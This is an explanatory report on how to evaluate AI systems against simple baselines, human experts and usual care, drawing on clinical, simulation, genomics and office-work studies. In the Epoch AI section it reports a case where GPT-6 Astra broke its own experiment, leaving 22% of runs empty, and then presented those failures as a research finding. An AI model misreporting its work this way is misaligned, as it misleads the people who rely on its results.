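A simple baseline can expose data leakage if it receives the same leaked data as the AI. In one clot study, the AI had a perfect AUC of 1.000 and a logistic regression had 0.992. Shah and colleagues warn that near-perfect results like these may come from leakage or from overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. When a regression also scores almost perfectly on a problem doctors find hard, the evaluator should check the data before praising either model.

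Results on the training cases are no substitute for results on new ones. One study used models to predict which children's platelet counts would fall after a procedure to close the ductus arteriosus. On the training cases, a random forest had an AUC of 0.81 and logistic regression had 0.68. The forest's AUC fell to 0.71 on new cases.

### How often researchers include a simple baseline

In the clot review, 21 of the 34 studies (62%) compared AI with a simple baseline, and one more compared it with surgeons' own assessments. Half of these 22 studies used a regression, usually one the researchers had built for the same study. Shah and colleagues count only three comparisons with validated risk scores, although their table lists the Caprini score in four. In one of those four, the AI result came from a combined model that included the Caprini score.

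In the ductus review, 5 of the 11 studies had a baseline, but two of the five used clinicians as the baseline. That leaves 3 of 11 (27%) with a simple baseline, close to the 5 of 15 that Lu and colleagues found for cancer mortality models. All these reviews are small and cover narrow topics. The review by Christodoulou and colleagues is larger, but it can't be used to estimate how often studies include a simple baseline because it included only studies that had made the comparison.

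The 12 clot studies with no comparison are hard to interpret. The Caprini score's AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.77 in the four studies that included it, so a reader cannot tell how well it would have done on the patients in the other 12.

### What the clinical comparisons find

Christodoulou and colleagues found 282 comparisons of AUC between logistic regression and machine learning, in papers published in 2016 and 2017. They judged each comparison on five points:

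- whether the testing was sound and clearly described
- whether researchers selected variables in advance for both methods or for neither
- whether they treated continuous measurements, such as age, in the same way
- whether both methods could draw on the same variables
- whether they corrected for rare outcomes in both methods or in neither

In the 145 comparisons that passed all five checks, machine learning had no advantage over regression on average. In the other 137, which were unfair or too poorly described to check, it did better by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. The fair comparisons do not rule out a small difference in either direction. If regression had an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for machine learning would run from about 0.71 to 0.78.

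These results are a poor guide to current AI. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than modern ones. The review also excluded models that used images or very large numbers of variables.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, explain that regression often does well on clinical tables because the datasets tend to be small and noisy, with few variables and fairly simple relationships between them. They cite evidence that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events (such as deaths or clots) per variable as logistic regression to give stable results. In the studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, the median was eight events per variable. A small study can therefore make machine learning look worse than it would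 with more data.

Later reviews have produced mixed results. In one review of 34 blood clot studies, 22 compared the AI with a baseline. The AI's median lead in AUC was 0.10, though it did worse than the baseline in three studies. According to the review's table, the median lead was about 0.14 over risk scores, a blood test, surgeons and other existing measures, but between 0.04 and 0.07 over the 11 regression models, depending on which of one study's two results is used. Even the smaller lead may be too high, because 31 of the 34 studies had a high risk of bias.

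In the largest ductus study, with 8,369 infants, the best machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.82 and logistic regression had 0.81. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). These averages come from different studies, so they do not show which method would do better on the same patients.

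Commercial products also need to be compared with simple alternatives. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared tools that warn hospital staff when a patient is getting worse. The National Early Warning Score, a free public points score, did better than the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used proprietary model, but worse than eCART, another proprietary model. A hospital that replaced the free score with the Epic model could have ended up with worse warnings, but rejecting all AI tools would have meant missing the improvement eCART offered.

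### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers predict how air and water move by solving partial differential equations. Standard numerical methods can solve these equations accurately but slowly, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method on such problems. In 76 of them, the researchers reported that machine learning did better.

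McGreivy and Hakim checked these 76 articles against two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method can run much faster on a coarser grid, where it is less accurate, so it is unfair to time an approximate network against a highly accurate standard method. The second rule is to use an efficient standard method, since some are orders of magnitude slower than others. In 60 of the articles (79%), the researchers broke at least one rule.

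They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method beat machine learning. Four of the ten show how far the results moved:

| Equation | Machine learning against the original baseline | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Advection (transport by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
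| Burgers' (a simplified flow) | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The ten were mainly highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Machine learning also kept an advantage in three of them. The comparisons leave out the resources needed to produce training data and train the network, so even a sevenfold gain may not yield a net saving for a user who needs only a few simulations.

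Selective reporting makes the problem worse. McGreivy and Hakim looked at another 60 articles on a type of neural network that researchers know to be slower than standard methods. Only five (8%) mentioned relative speed or the computation required in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles (80%) in which machine learning appeared to do better. Someone who reads only the published speed comparisons will therefore see too few of the failures.

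### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

Biologists want to predict how turning a gene up or down affects a cell, which could help them choose drug targets without testing every possibility in the laboratory. Several groups have built foundation models that learn general patterns from data on millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other deep-learning models.

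In the first test, the models had to predict the activity of 1,000 genes after an experiment had turned up two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and the other 62 pairs were the test. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. Their main baseline simply added the two separate effects:

predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity

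The subtraction is needed because both measurements include the cell's normal activity. This baseline used no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors. By design, it cannot predict interactions, where the effect of two changes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that predicted no change.

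In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the training experiments. None was consistently more accurate than simply predicting the average effect across the training data, or than a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum of a few features. The most accurate method was a linear model that also used results from experiments on another type of cell.

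Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the AI models' developers to review the study's code, to avoid putting the models at a disadvantage. One group sent a correction, but it made that group's model less accurate, so the researchers kept the original version. They also suggest why earlier tests had been more favourable to the AI. The developers of scGPT, one of the foundation models, had compared it with a linear model that seems to have predicted no change for any new gene. The study's main limitation is that it used only four datasets, all on cancer cells.

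Other researchers have since challenged this conclusion. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that common measures of error cannot reliably separate good predictions from uninformative ones. Most genes barely react to a typical change, so predicting the average gives a small error but little insight into what a particular gene does. On measures that could make the distinction, deep-learning models beat the average and linear baselines across 14 datasets, and in some cases they also beat the additive one. A simple baseline can therefore win because the measure is unsuitable, and evaluators have to check for this before concluding that the AI has failed.

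The size of the dataset also matters. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 600 models. It also found little benefit from foundation models on the gene-pair dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used. But on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 changed genes in each of four cell types, some models were clearly better than simple baselines. In one cell type, the best model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error.

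That model was partly a simple method. It took descriptions of genes from a network of known protein interactions and predicted a new gene's effect by averaging the effects of the most similar genes. More elaborate prediction methods did no better. The model's advantage came mainly from better information about genes, which an evaluator should also give to the baseline.

Newer models have overtaken some of the 2025 baselines. Valence Labs reports that its *TxPert* model, which combines several databases of gene relationships, beats the additive baseline on new pairs of genes. But *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with three baselines and found that the complex models did not consistently beat the baselines. The ranking changed with the measure. For new drugs, one deep-learning model correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall in about 81%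 of cases, but its predicted changes were less than 30% of the real size. A linear baseline came closest to the right overall size but got the direction right only 49% of the time, which is about chance.

Open competitions put more effort into both the AI models and the baselines. More than 1,200 teams submitted results to a 2025 contest on this problem, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error, though they made clear progress on identifying the most affected genes. The winning team found that AI alone did not reliably beat statistical baselines on two of the three measures, so it gave its model simple averages from the training data as extra inputs. Turbine's team entered a regression method from 1970 that led the contest for a while and finished 15th, according to the company's *How did we get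 a regression model to the top* (2025).

For a laboratory choosing which genes to study, the relevant measure is probably how many of the most affected genes a model finds, so it should compare models on that measure, using cells unlike those in the training data. When Mao and colleagues chose less similar cancer cells for the test, the overlap between the predicted and actual top 50 genes fell by 21% on average, while a common measure of overall agreement fell by only 3%.

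### Simple baselines for AI agents

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps such as searching files, running code or changing records, the simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. Suppose a test has 100 customer requests, and in 30 of them the right response is to leave the account unchanged because the customer isn't entitled to a refund. If the test checks only the final state of the account, an agent that does nothing scores 30%. An agent that scores 50% may have handled only 20 of the other 70 requests correctly, so the evaluator should report scores for the two groups separately.

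A stronger baseline is a fixed script with access to the same records. Many office tasks follow a few common patterns. A script that handles those and passes other cases to staff may be cheaper and easier to check than an agent. The "naive" submissions in TasteVal serve a similar purpose in research tasks.

Evaluators can also give the agent's underlying model the same task in a single request, or let it try several times and keep the first answer that passes an automatic check. These baselines can show whether the agent's extra planning and tools are worth their cost, but not whether the task needs AI, since they use AI themselves. For a fair comparison, each method needs the same budget and access to the check, because being able to test answers is an advantage.

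### When no simple method can compete

Simple baselines make less sense for images and free text. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for these kinds of data, and someone has to turn a scan into numbers before a regression can use it. A radiology department gains little from learning that an AI reads X-rays better than a formula applied to raw pixels.

Even so, some information about an image may be easy to measure. One of the ductus studies used chest X-rays from a group of 4,617 infants. A model that combined clinical data with a neural network's full description of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.75. Replacing that description with a few ratios, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, gave an AUC of 0.74. Both models used machine learning, so neither was a simple baseline, but the result suggests a regression on the ratios would have been worth testing.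 A regression on the clinical data alone would also have shown how much the X-ray added.

A large dataset is a weaker reason to skip the comparison. The foundation models for cells had been trained on millions of examples and still performed worse than a baseline that just added two numbers. In the study by Cole and colleagues, the amount of data on the specific task mattered more. A developer who believes that no simple method can compete can usually test this in a few days, and if the simple method does worse, that result is useful evidence for the AI.

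Where simple methods fail, the evaluator should compare the AI with the people who do the task or with current practice. Another ductus study compared an AI with a neonatologist at detecting the condition from recordings of newborns' heart sounds. At the same specificity, the AI detected 72% of cases and the neonatologist 62%. One doctor working only from recordings is a limited baseline, but a more informative one than a formula nobody would use to interpret heart sounds.

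## Measuring how well people do the same task

A claim that an AI system performs "above human level" means little unless the evaluator says which people took the test and under what conditions, because changing either can reverse the result.

### Choosing the people

Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 hard yes-or-no questions about employment law. An evaluator gives the same questions to members of the public, five solicitors in general practice and a group of employment-law specialists. The solicitors score 52%, 58%, 62%, 68% and 80%.

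| Human baseline (invented figures) | Score | The model's 70% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of the public | 54% | Above human |
| Average solicitor | 64% | Above human |
| Majority vote of the five solicitors | 75% | Below human |
| Average specialist | 78% | Below human |
| Best solicitor | 80% | Below human |

The relevant comparison is with the people who would do the work if the organisation didn't use the AI. A law firm that would otherwise send legal questions to a specialist should compare the model with specialists. A free advice website whose users can't afford a lawyer should compare the model with what those users could find out for themselves.

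The choice between the average, the best and a team also depends on current practice. The average suits a firm that gives each case to whoever is free, while a team score suits work that a panel or a second reader normally checks. The 75% in the table assumes the solicitors make their mistakes independently. But people tend to find the same questions hard, so voting would probably help less.

The best score is the hardest to interpret because it tends to rise with the number of people tested, just as the best score among versions of a model tends to rise with the number of versions a developer tries. An evaluator who wants to know how good the top-scoring solicitor is should test her again on new questions.

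Five solicitors are also too few to show that the model beats the average solicitor. If solicitors in general vary as much as these five, the 95% confidence interval for their average score runs from about 51% to 77%, which includes the model's 70%. With 50 solicitors and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 61% to 67%. Adding more questions would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the solicitors.

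### Tools, time, pay and marking

People should have the tools they would have at work. The diagnosis study described earlier showed that testing them without those tools exaggerates the AI's advantage. Evaluators also have to watch for participants who work from home and use a chatbot without saying so, because their scores are no longer a baseline for people without AI.

People score below their real ability when they have too little time. A flat fee per question can have the same effect because it rewards speed. Adding a bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to check their work. The evaluator should report the time and cost for both the people and the AI. If an AI matches a professional's quality in a tenth of the time, it may be worth using even though it scores no higher.

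GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, shows how much effort a careful comparison can take. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, it covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, and the professionals who designed the tasks had at least four years' experience. Their average was 14 years. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that each task would take an expert four to seven hours on average. Other experts and the AI models then did the tasks, and a third group graded the work without knowing which came from a person. Blinding matters because graders who know the source may be harsher or more lenient towards the AI.

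The people and the model should also answer the same questions, in the same format and under the same marking rules. Expert time is expensive, so evaluators may give people only a sample of the questions. They should then compare the people's scores with the model's scores on that sample, because the rest of the test may be easier or harder.

The pass mark can matter as much as the choice of people. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant the work was usable without edits, and models in late 2025 reached it in about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior" work, never exceeded 50%, however long they had. Judging whether AI is better or worse than people also requires knowing how often people reach these scores. The models would be slightly ahead of employees who produce usable work 60% of the time, but far behind employees who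 do so 90% of the time.

### How often benchmarks include a human baseline

Most benchmarks for language models have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 32.4%, or about 144, included a comparison with people. The figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately well across the review's questions. The review does not cover benchmarks published after 2024.

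A benchmark meant only to rank models does not need a human baseline. The baseline matters when someone uses the result to decide whether AI should do a job. Without it, the reader cannot tell whether a model that scores 60% is better than every professional or worse than a trainee.

Including people doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A model could beat professionals on exam-style questions and still be worse at their work, which may involve finding the relevant documents or noticing that a client has asked the wrong question.

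The test itself may also be faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, reviews benchmarks for quality. In its latest batch, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others. If an answer key contains mistakes, for example, an expert can lose marks for correct answers, and the human baseline will be too low.

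### System cards and the STREAM standard

System cards often include tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. For these tests, a missing human baseline can hide a risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. If a test has a human baseline, the system card should explain:

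- who the people were and how the evaluators recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the evaluators obtained their performance, which would include the working conditions

Under STREAM, a developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and provide and explain another comparison. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet all these criteria with a baseline of three badly chosen people, though readers would be able to see the problem.

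*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests problem-solving in laboratory work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for it, but Google DeepMind did not.

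Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on its chemical and biological tests. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether its abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, and the model then appeared to perform at expert level. It beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

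The added scores also have a flaw. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to each question, while Gemini had to pick only one. The experts' task was considerably harder, so the comparison exaggerates Gemini's advantage. It is less clear how much this affects the overall conclusion, because the other five tests do not have this mismatch.

OpenAI's results show how much the answer format can matter. When o3 had to pick one answer, it scored 59% on the virology test, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models the harder version, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could meaningfully measure. A human baseline from one version of a test is therefore a poor guide to results on another.

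The three system cards also left out much of the other information that STREAM calls for. Counting criteria that were only partly met, Google DeepMind met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any test, and Anthropic no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published detailed results, so the industry as a whole probably reports less than these figures suggest.

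Reed and colleagues' audit cannot show whether system cards have improved in 2026. They had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but confirming this would take a similar audit of newer cards. More human comparisons alone would not be enough, since a card can report that a model beats "experts" without explaining who they were.

### The few doctors behind early claims about AI

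Medical researchers were making strong claims from small human baselines well before the current language models. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of them, the researchers claimed in the abstract that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians. The median comparison group had four experts, so one unusually good or bad doctor could determine whether the AI appeared to do better.

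Only six of the 81 studies tested the AI in a real clinical setting. Most compared it with only a few doctors, who were not working as they normally would. A radiologist in a hospital can usually look at earlier scans and the patient's notes, so an experiment that withholds them makes the AI look better.

Comparisons with people look far more common in the 2025 cancer review mentioned earlier, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*. Clinicians were the only comparison in 40 of its 56 studies (71%), more than twice the share that Bean and colleagues found for language-model benchmarks. But the review included only studies of clinical usefulness, and one way a study could qualify was by comparing an AI with clinicians.

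The reviewers read 636 full papers to find these 56. They also required tests on separate sets of patients and publication in a highly ranked journal. The 71% therefore describes how researchers assess usefulness when they do so, not how often they assess it.

The assessments of usefulness involved 499 clinicians in total, an average of about 12 per study if they were all in the 41 studies that compared AI with clinicians. The median in the earlier review was four, but the two figures do not show that human baselines tripled in size, because a few large studies can raise an average without changing the median.

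### Testing people with and without AI

Even a well-designed contest between an AI and a group of experts may not match how people will use the system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that such contests measure how well AI could replace people, when evaluators should measure how much more people can achieve with it. They also worry that developers have a reason to build whatever the benchmarks reward. In a solo contest, an AI gets no credit for asking a useful question or making its mistakes easy to spot.

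Separate scores for an AI and a person cannot show how well they will do together, because that also depends on how well the person can judge the AI's answers. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, and they never make a mistake on the same case. If the doctor always recognises which answer is right when they disagree, the pair will be right every time. If she always chooses the wrong one, they will be right in only 70% of cases, which is worse than either alone.

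Kulveit and colleagues cite both good and bad results from people working with AI. In one study of appraising scientific evidence, people working with AI were right 89–96% of the time and did better than people or AI alone. Another study found that a more accurate AI could make the team less effective, because people had trouble predicting when a complex model would be wrong. In a study of creative work, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model gave them feedback, but experts did worse when the model wrote most of the text, because they stayed too close to its draft.

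The most informative experiment has three conditions: people with their ordinary tools, people with those tools plus the AI, and the AI alone. Comparing the first two shows what the AI adds to people's work. Adding the third shows whether the organisation would do better to let the AI act alone. Uplift studies apply the first two conditions to dangerous tasks.

People's performance varies, which makes these experiments noisy. To reduce the noise, evaluators can have each participant do some tasks with the AI and different ones without it, in random order, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. They can also measure how long the tasks take, how much mental effort they require, and whether people rely on the AI more when it is right.

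A more serious objection is the time and money it takes to test people. A developer can run a model on thousands of questions overnight, but recruiting professionals may take months, and by then the model may be out of date. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of the model alone for screening, simulated users for refining the design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue and emotions. For example, a simulated nurse may check every alert at the end of a shift when a real nurse would not.

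The case against solo tests is weaker where the system will act alone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need them. They also cite an automatic classification by Anthropic in which a narrow majority of the tasks people did with its models (52%, up from 47% in 2025) supported human work. An evaluator should choose the test that matches the proposed use, and run both solo and joint tests if the organisation has not decided how much to leave to the AI.

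### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, published in October. Epoch scored the models on the same criteria it uses for employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best two of the six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

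Hong and colleagues explain why 65% is still a failure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. An employee who submitted this would have to redo the work, even if it met most of the other criteria.

Newer models did no better at meeting the full standard. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. As in the employment-law example, the verdict on that task depends on whether the baseline is a contractor or an employee.

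Epoch's standard has the advantage of coming from a real employer with a real decision to make. But it is a list of what good work should contain, which is not quite a human baseline. Employees' first drafts may also score below 100%, and the only way to know by how much is to grade them on the same criteria. If a typical first draft scored 85%, Fable 5.2 would be close to human performance despite failing every task.

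The choice of tasks also affects the average. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the test challenging, but the score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October round had 11 tasks. That is too few to represent everything Epoch does, whichever tasks are chosen.

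An imperfect AI draft may still save time. If an employee takes ten hours to write a report but four hours to check and correct an AI draft, the AI is useful even if it scores well below 100%. If finding the draft's mistakes takes twelve hours, she should write the report from scratch. Epoch's scores don't measure whether a draft saves time, so an employer who wants AI to help staff instead of replacing them should measure how long it takes to finish a report with and without it.

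### When models do better than experts

On some tests, the best models now score so close to the maximum that there is little room to compare them with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a 2026 launch announcement, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires players to explore and solve unfamiliar environments. OpenAI describes this score as the upper limit of what the test can measure. At that limit, a human baseline can show that the model has passed people, but not by how much.

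People's performance can still show other things, such as how efficiently they reach an answer. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is more informative than the near-perfect score, but its meaning depends on whether the baseline represents a typical player or a very good one.

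Grading becomes harder when a model is more accurate than the experts who write the answer key. Suppose a panel of doctors agrees on the wrong diagnosis in 5 of 100 cases. An AI that is right every time will score 95%, while a doctor who shares the panel's mistakes will score 100%. The evaluator needs a reference standard that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion, such as a biopsy or what later happens to the patient. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof.

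An organisation also needs to know how its own staff perform, even if the AI outperforms the world's best experts. Such a model may add little at a hospital whose staff already make almost no mistakes on routine cases, while a weaker model could prevent many errors at a clinic with no specialist.

If staff will supervise the AI, the evaluator should also measure how many of its mistakes they catch. An expert who is less accurate than the model overall may still catch some of its errors, but she may also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects eight of them but introduces 15 new ones. Her review raises the total to 27, so the hospital would need to change how she reviews cases or limit which ones she can overrule.

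## Testing clinical AI against usual care

To find out whether an AI system improves patients' health, researchers have to compare patients treated with its help to similar patients who get usual care. They rarely do this for language models. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025, but only 19 were randomised trials with real patient data.

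| What the study used | Studies | Share of all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Real patient data in a prospective randomised trial | 19 | 0.4% |

Comparisons between models and people were more common. Chen and colleagues counted 1,046, and the models did better in 33% of them. The other 67% may include ties, so people did not necessarily do better in all of those. The results depended heavily on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had, so a hospital can't use the 33% to predict how a model would compare with its own staff.

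At least a quarter of the studies had a sample smaller than 30. A model that gets 24 of 30 cases right scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%.

Narrower reviews have found similar gaps. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health. In 83% of them, researchers prompted the model without involving human participants, and only three were controlled trials. Wadie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of portable imaging. Thirteen measured effects on the process of care, such as time to diagnosis, and four recorded what clinicians did in response to the AI, but none measured what happened to patients.

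Usual care is a more common comparison in research on digital health tools in general. *Methodological approaches and author-reported limitations in evaluation studies of digital health technologies* (Gityamwi, Armes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 studies of tools for cancer, diabetes and cardiovascular disease. Of these, 65 compared the tool with usual care, 29 with another intervention and 15 with a waiting list. The review included only studies that measured clinical outcomes, so usual-care comparisons are probably less common in the field as a whole.

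### Choosing the control group

The control group should get the care that patients would receive if the hospital did not adopt the AI. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains how VITAL-MD, a trial in four South Korean hospitals, applied this principle. The AI, DeepCARS, uses routine measurements of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The hospitals already used early warning scores to identify patients who might need a rapid response team. DeepCARS replaced those scores, and the teams continued to work as before.

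Kim and colleagues rejected a comparison with unmonitored patients partly because withholding standard monitoring from people at risk would be unethical. The comparison also wouldn't have measured what a hospital gains by replacing its existing scores with the AI. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients have a cardiac arrest without monitoring, 8 with the existing scores and 7 with the AI. A trial against unmonitored patients would show that the AI prevents three arrests per 1,000 patients, but a hospital that switched from its existing scores would prevent only one.

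The existing warning scores may not be much better than using no score. A Cochrane review cited by Kim and colleagues concluded that warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. If so, comparing the AI with the existing scores would give similar results to comparing it with no score, but only the comparison with the existing scores is ethical and matches the decision the hospital has to make.

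The researchers also set the alert threshold at each hospital so that DeepCARS would raise about as many alerts as the existing system. Otherwise, the AI might find more patients in danger only because it raised more alerts, and the hospital could also do that by lowering the existing system's threshold.

VITAL-MD has a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the AI at a randomly assigned time. Each hospital therefore serves as its own control. But more hospitals use the AI in the later months, so the analysis has to separate the AI's effect from other changes over the year, such as winter infections. This is difficult with only four hospitals.

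The main analysis covers only patients whose DeepCARS score crosses the alert threshold. It therefore leaves out patients who have a cardiac arrest without triggering an alert, including any whom the old scores would have flagged. A secondary analysis will cover the patients who stay below the threshold, and the main analysis is not enough to conclude that the AI is better without it.

The researchers expected to enrol about 73,000 patients, of whom about 7,000 would cross the threshold. This would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the cardiac arrest rate among those 7,000 from 6.7% to about 4.0%, but they could easily miss a smaller effect that would still be valuable. They expect results in 2027. Staff of VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, are among the authors.

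A control group can also be less skilled than the people who would normally do the work. In one case in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 85.3% of the students with a language model identified a rare disease of the blood vessels, compared with none of the control group. That is useful evidence for a medical school, but a rheumatology clinic would need a control group of rheumatologists.

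### When members of the public use a chatbot

The clearest example of a misleading model-only test comes from a University of Oxford team. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial with 1,298 people in the UK and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine.

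When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, people who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than those who used chatbots.

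A health service that compared the models' scores when tested alone with the results people get by searching would have expected a chatbot to raise correct identification from about 40% to 95%. In the trial, the chatbots did not improve identification and may have made it worse. The model-only test was less misleading about the course of action, but still suggested an advantage that people did not get.

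Much of the problem arose in the conversations. The researchers read 30 of them and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making*, 2026). Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis. Science News describes two people who asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model told them to seek immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

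*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that a ready-made case skips the first stage of a consultation, working out which facts matter. A doctor who hears about a terrible headache would normally ask how quickly it started. The paper tests whether models ask such questions, correct unsafe plans and recognise when they know too little to judge urgency. These checks are a cheap way to find some problems early. They can't replace tests involving human participants, because the Oxford team found that neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people.

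The trial's participants were acting out written scenarios, so they could not answer questions about symptoms the scenarios left out. Real patients could answer, but they might also be frightened or in pain.

The models, among the best available in late 2024, are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A larger trial in China has compared a language-model chatbot with ordinary internet searches. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered the trial as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, with 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but does not appear to have published the results. Nor does anyone appear to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with 2026 models. It is therefore unknown whether current chatbots help the public more than a search engine does.

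More recent tests have mostly left out users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers varied 60 written cases in 16 ways and collected 960 responses. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the test format.

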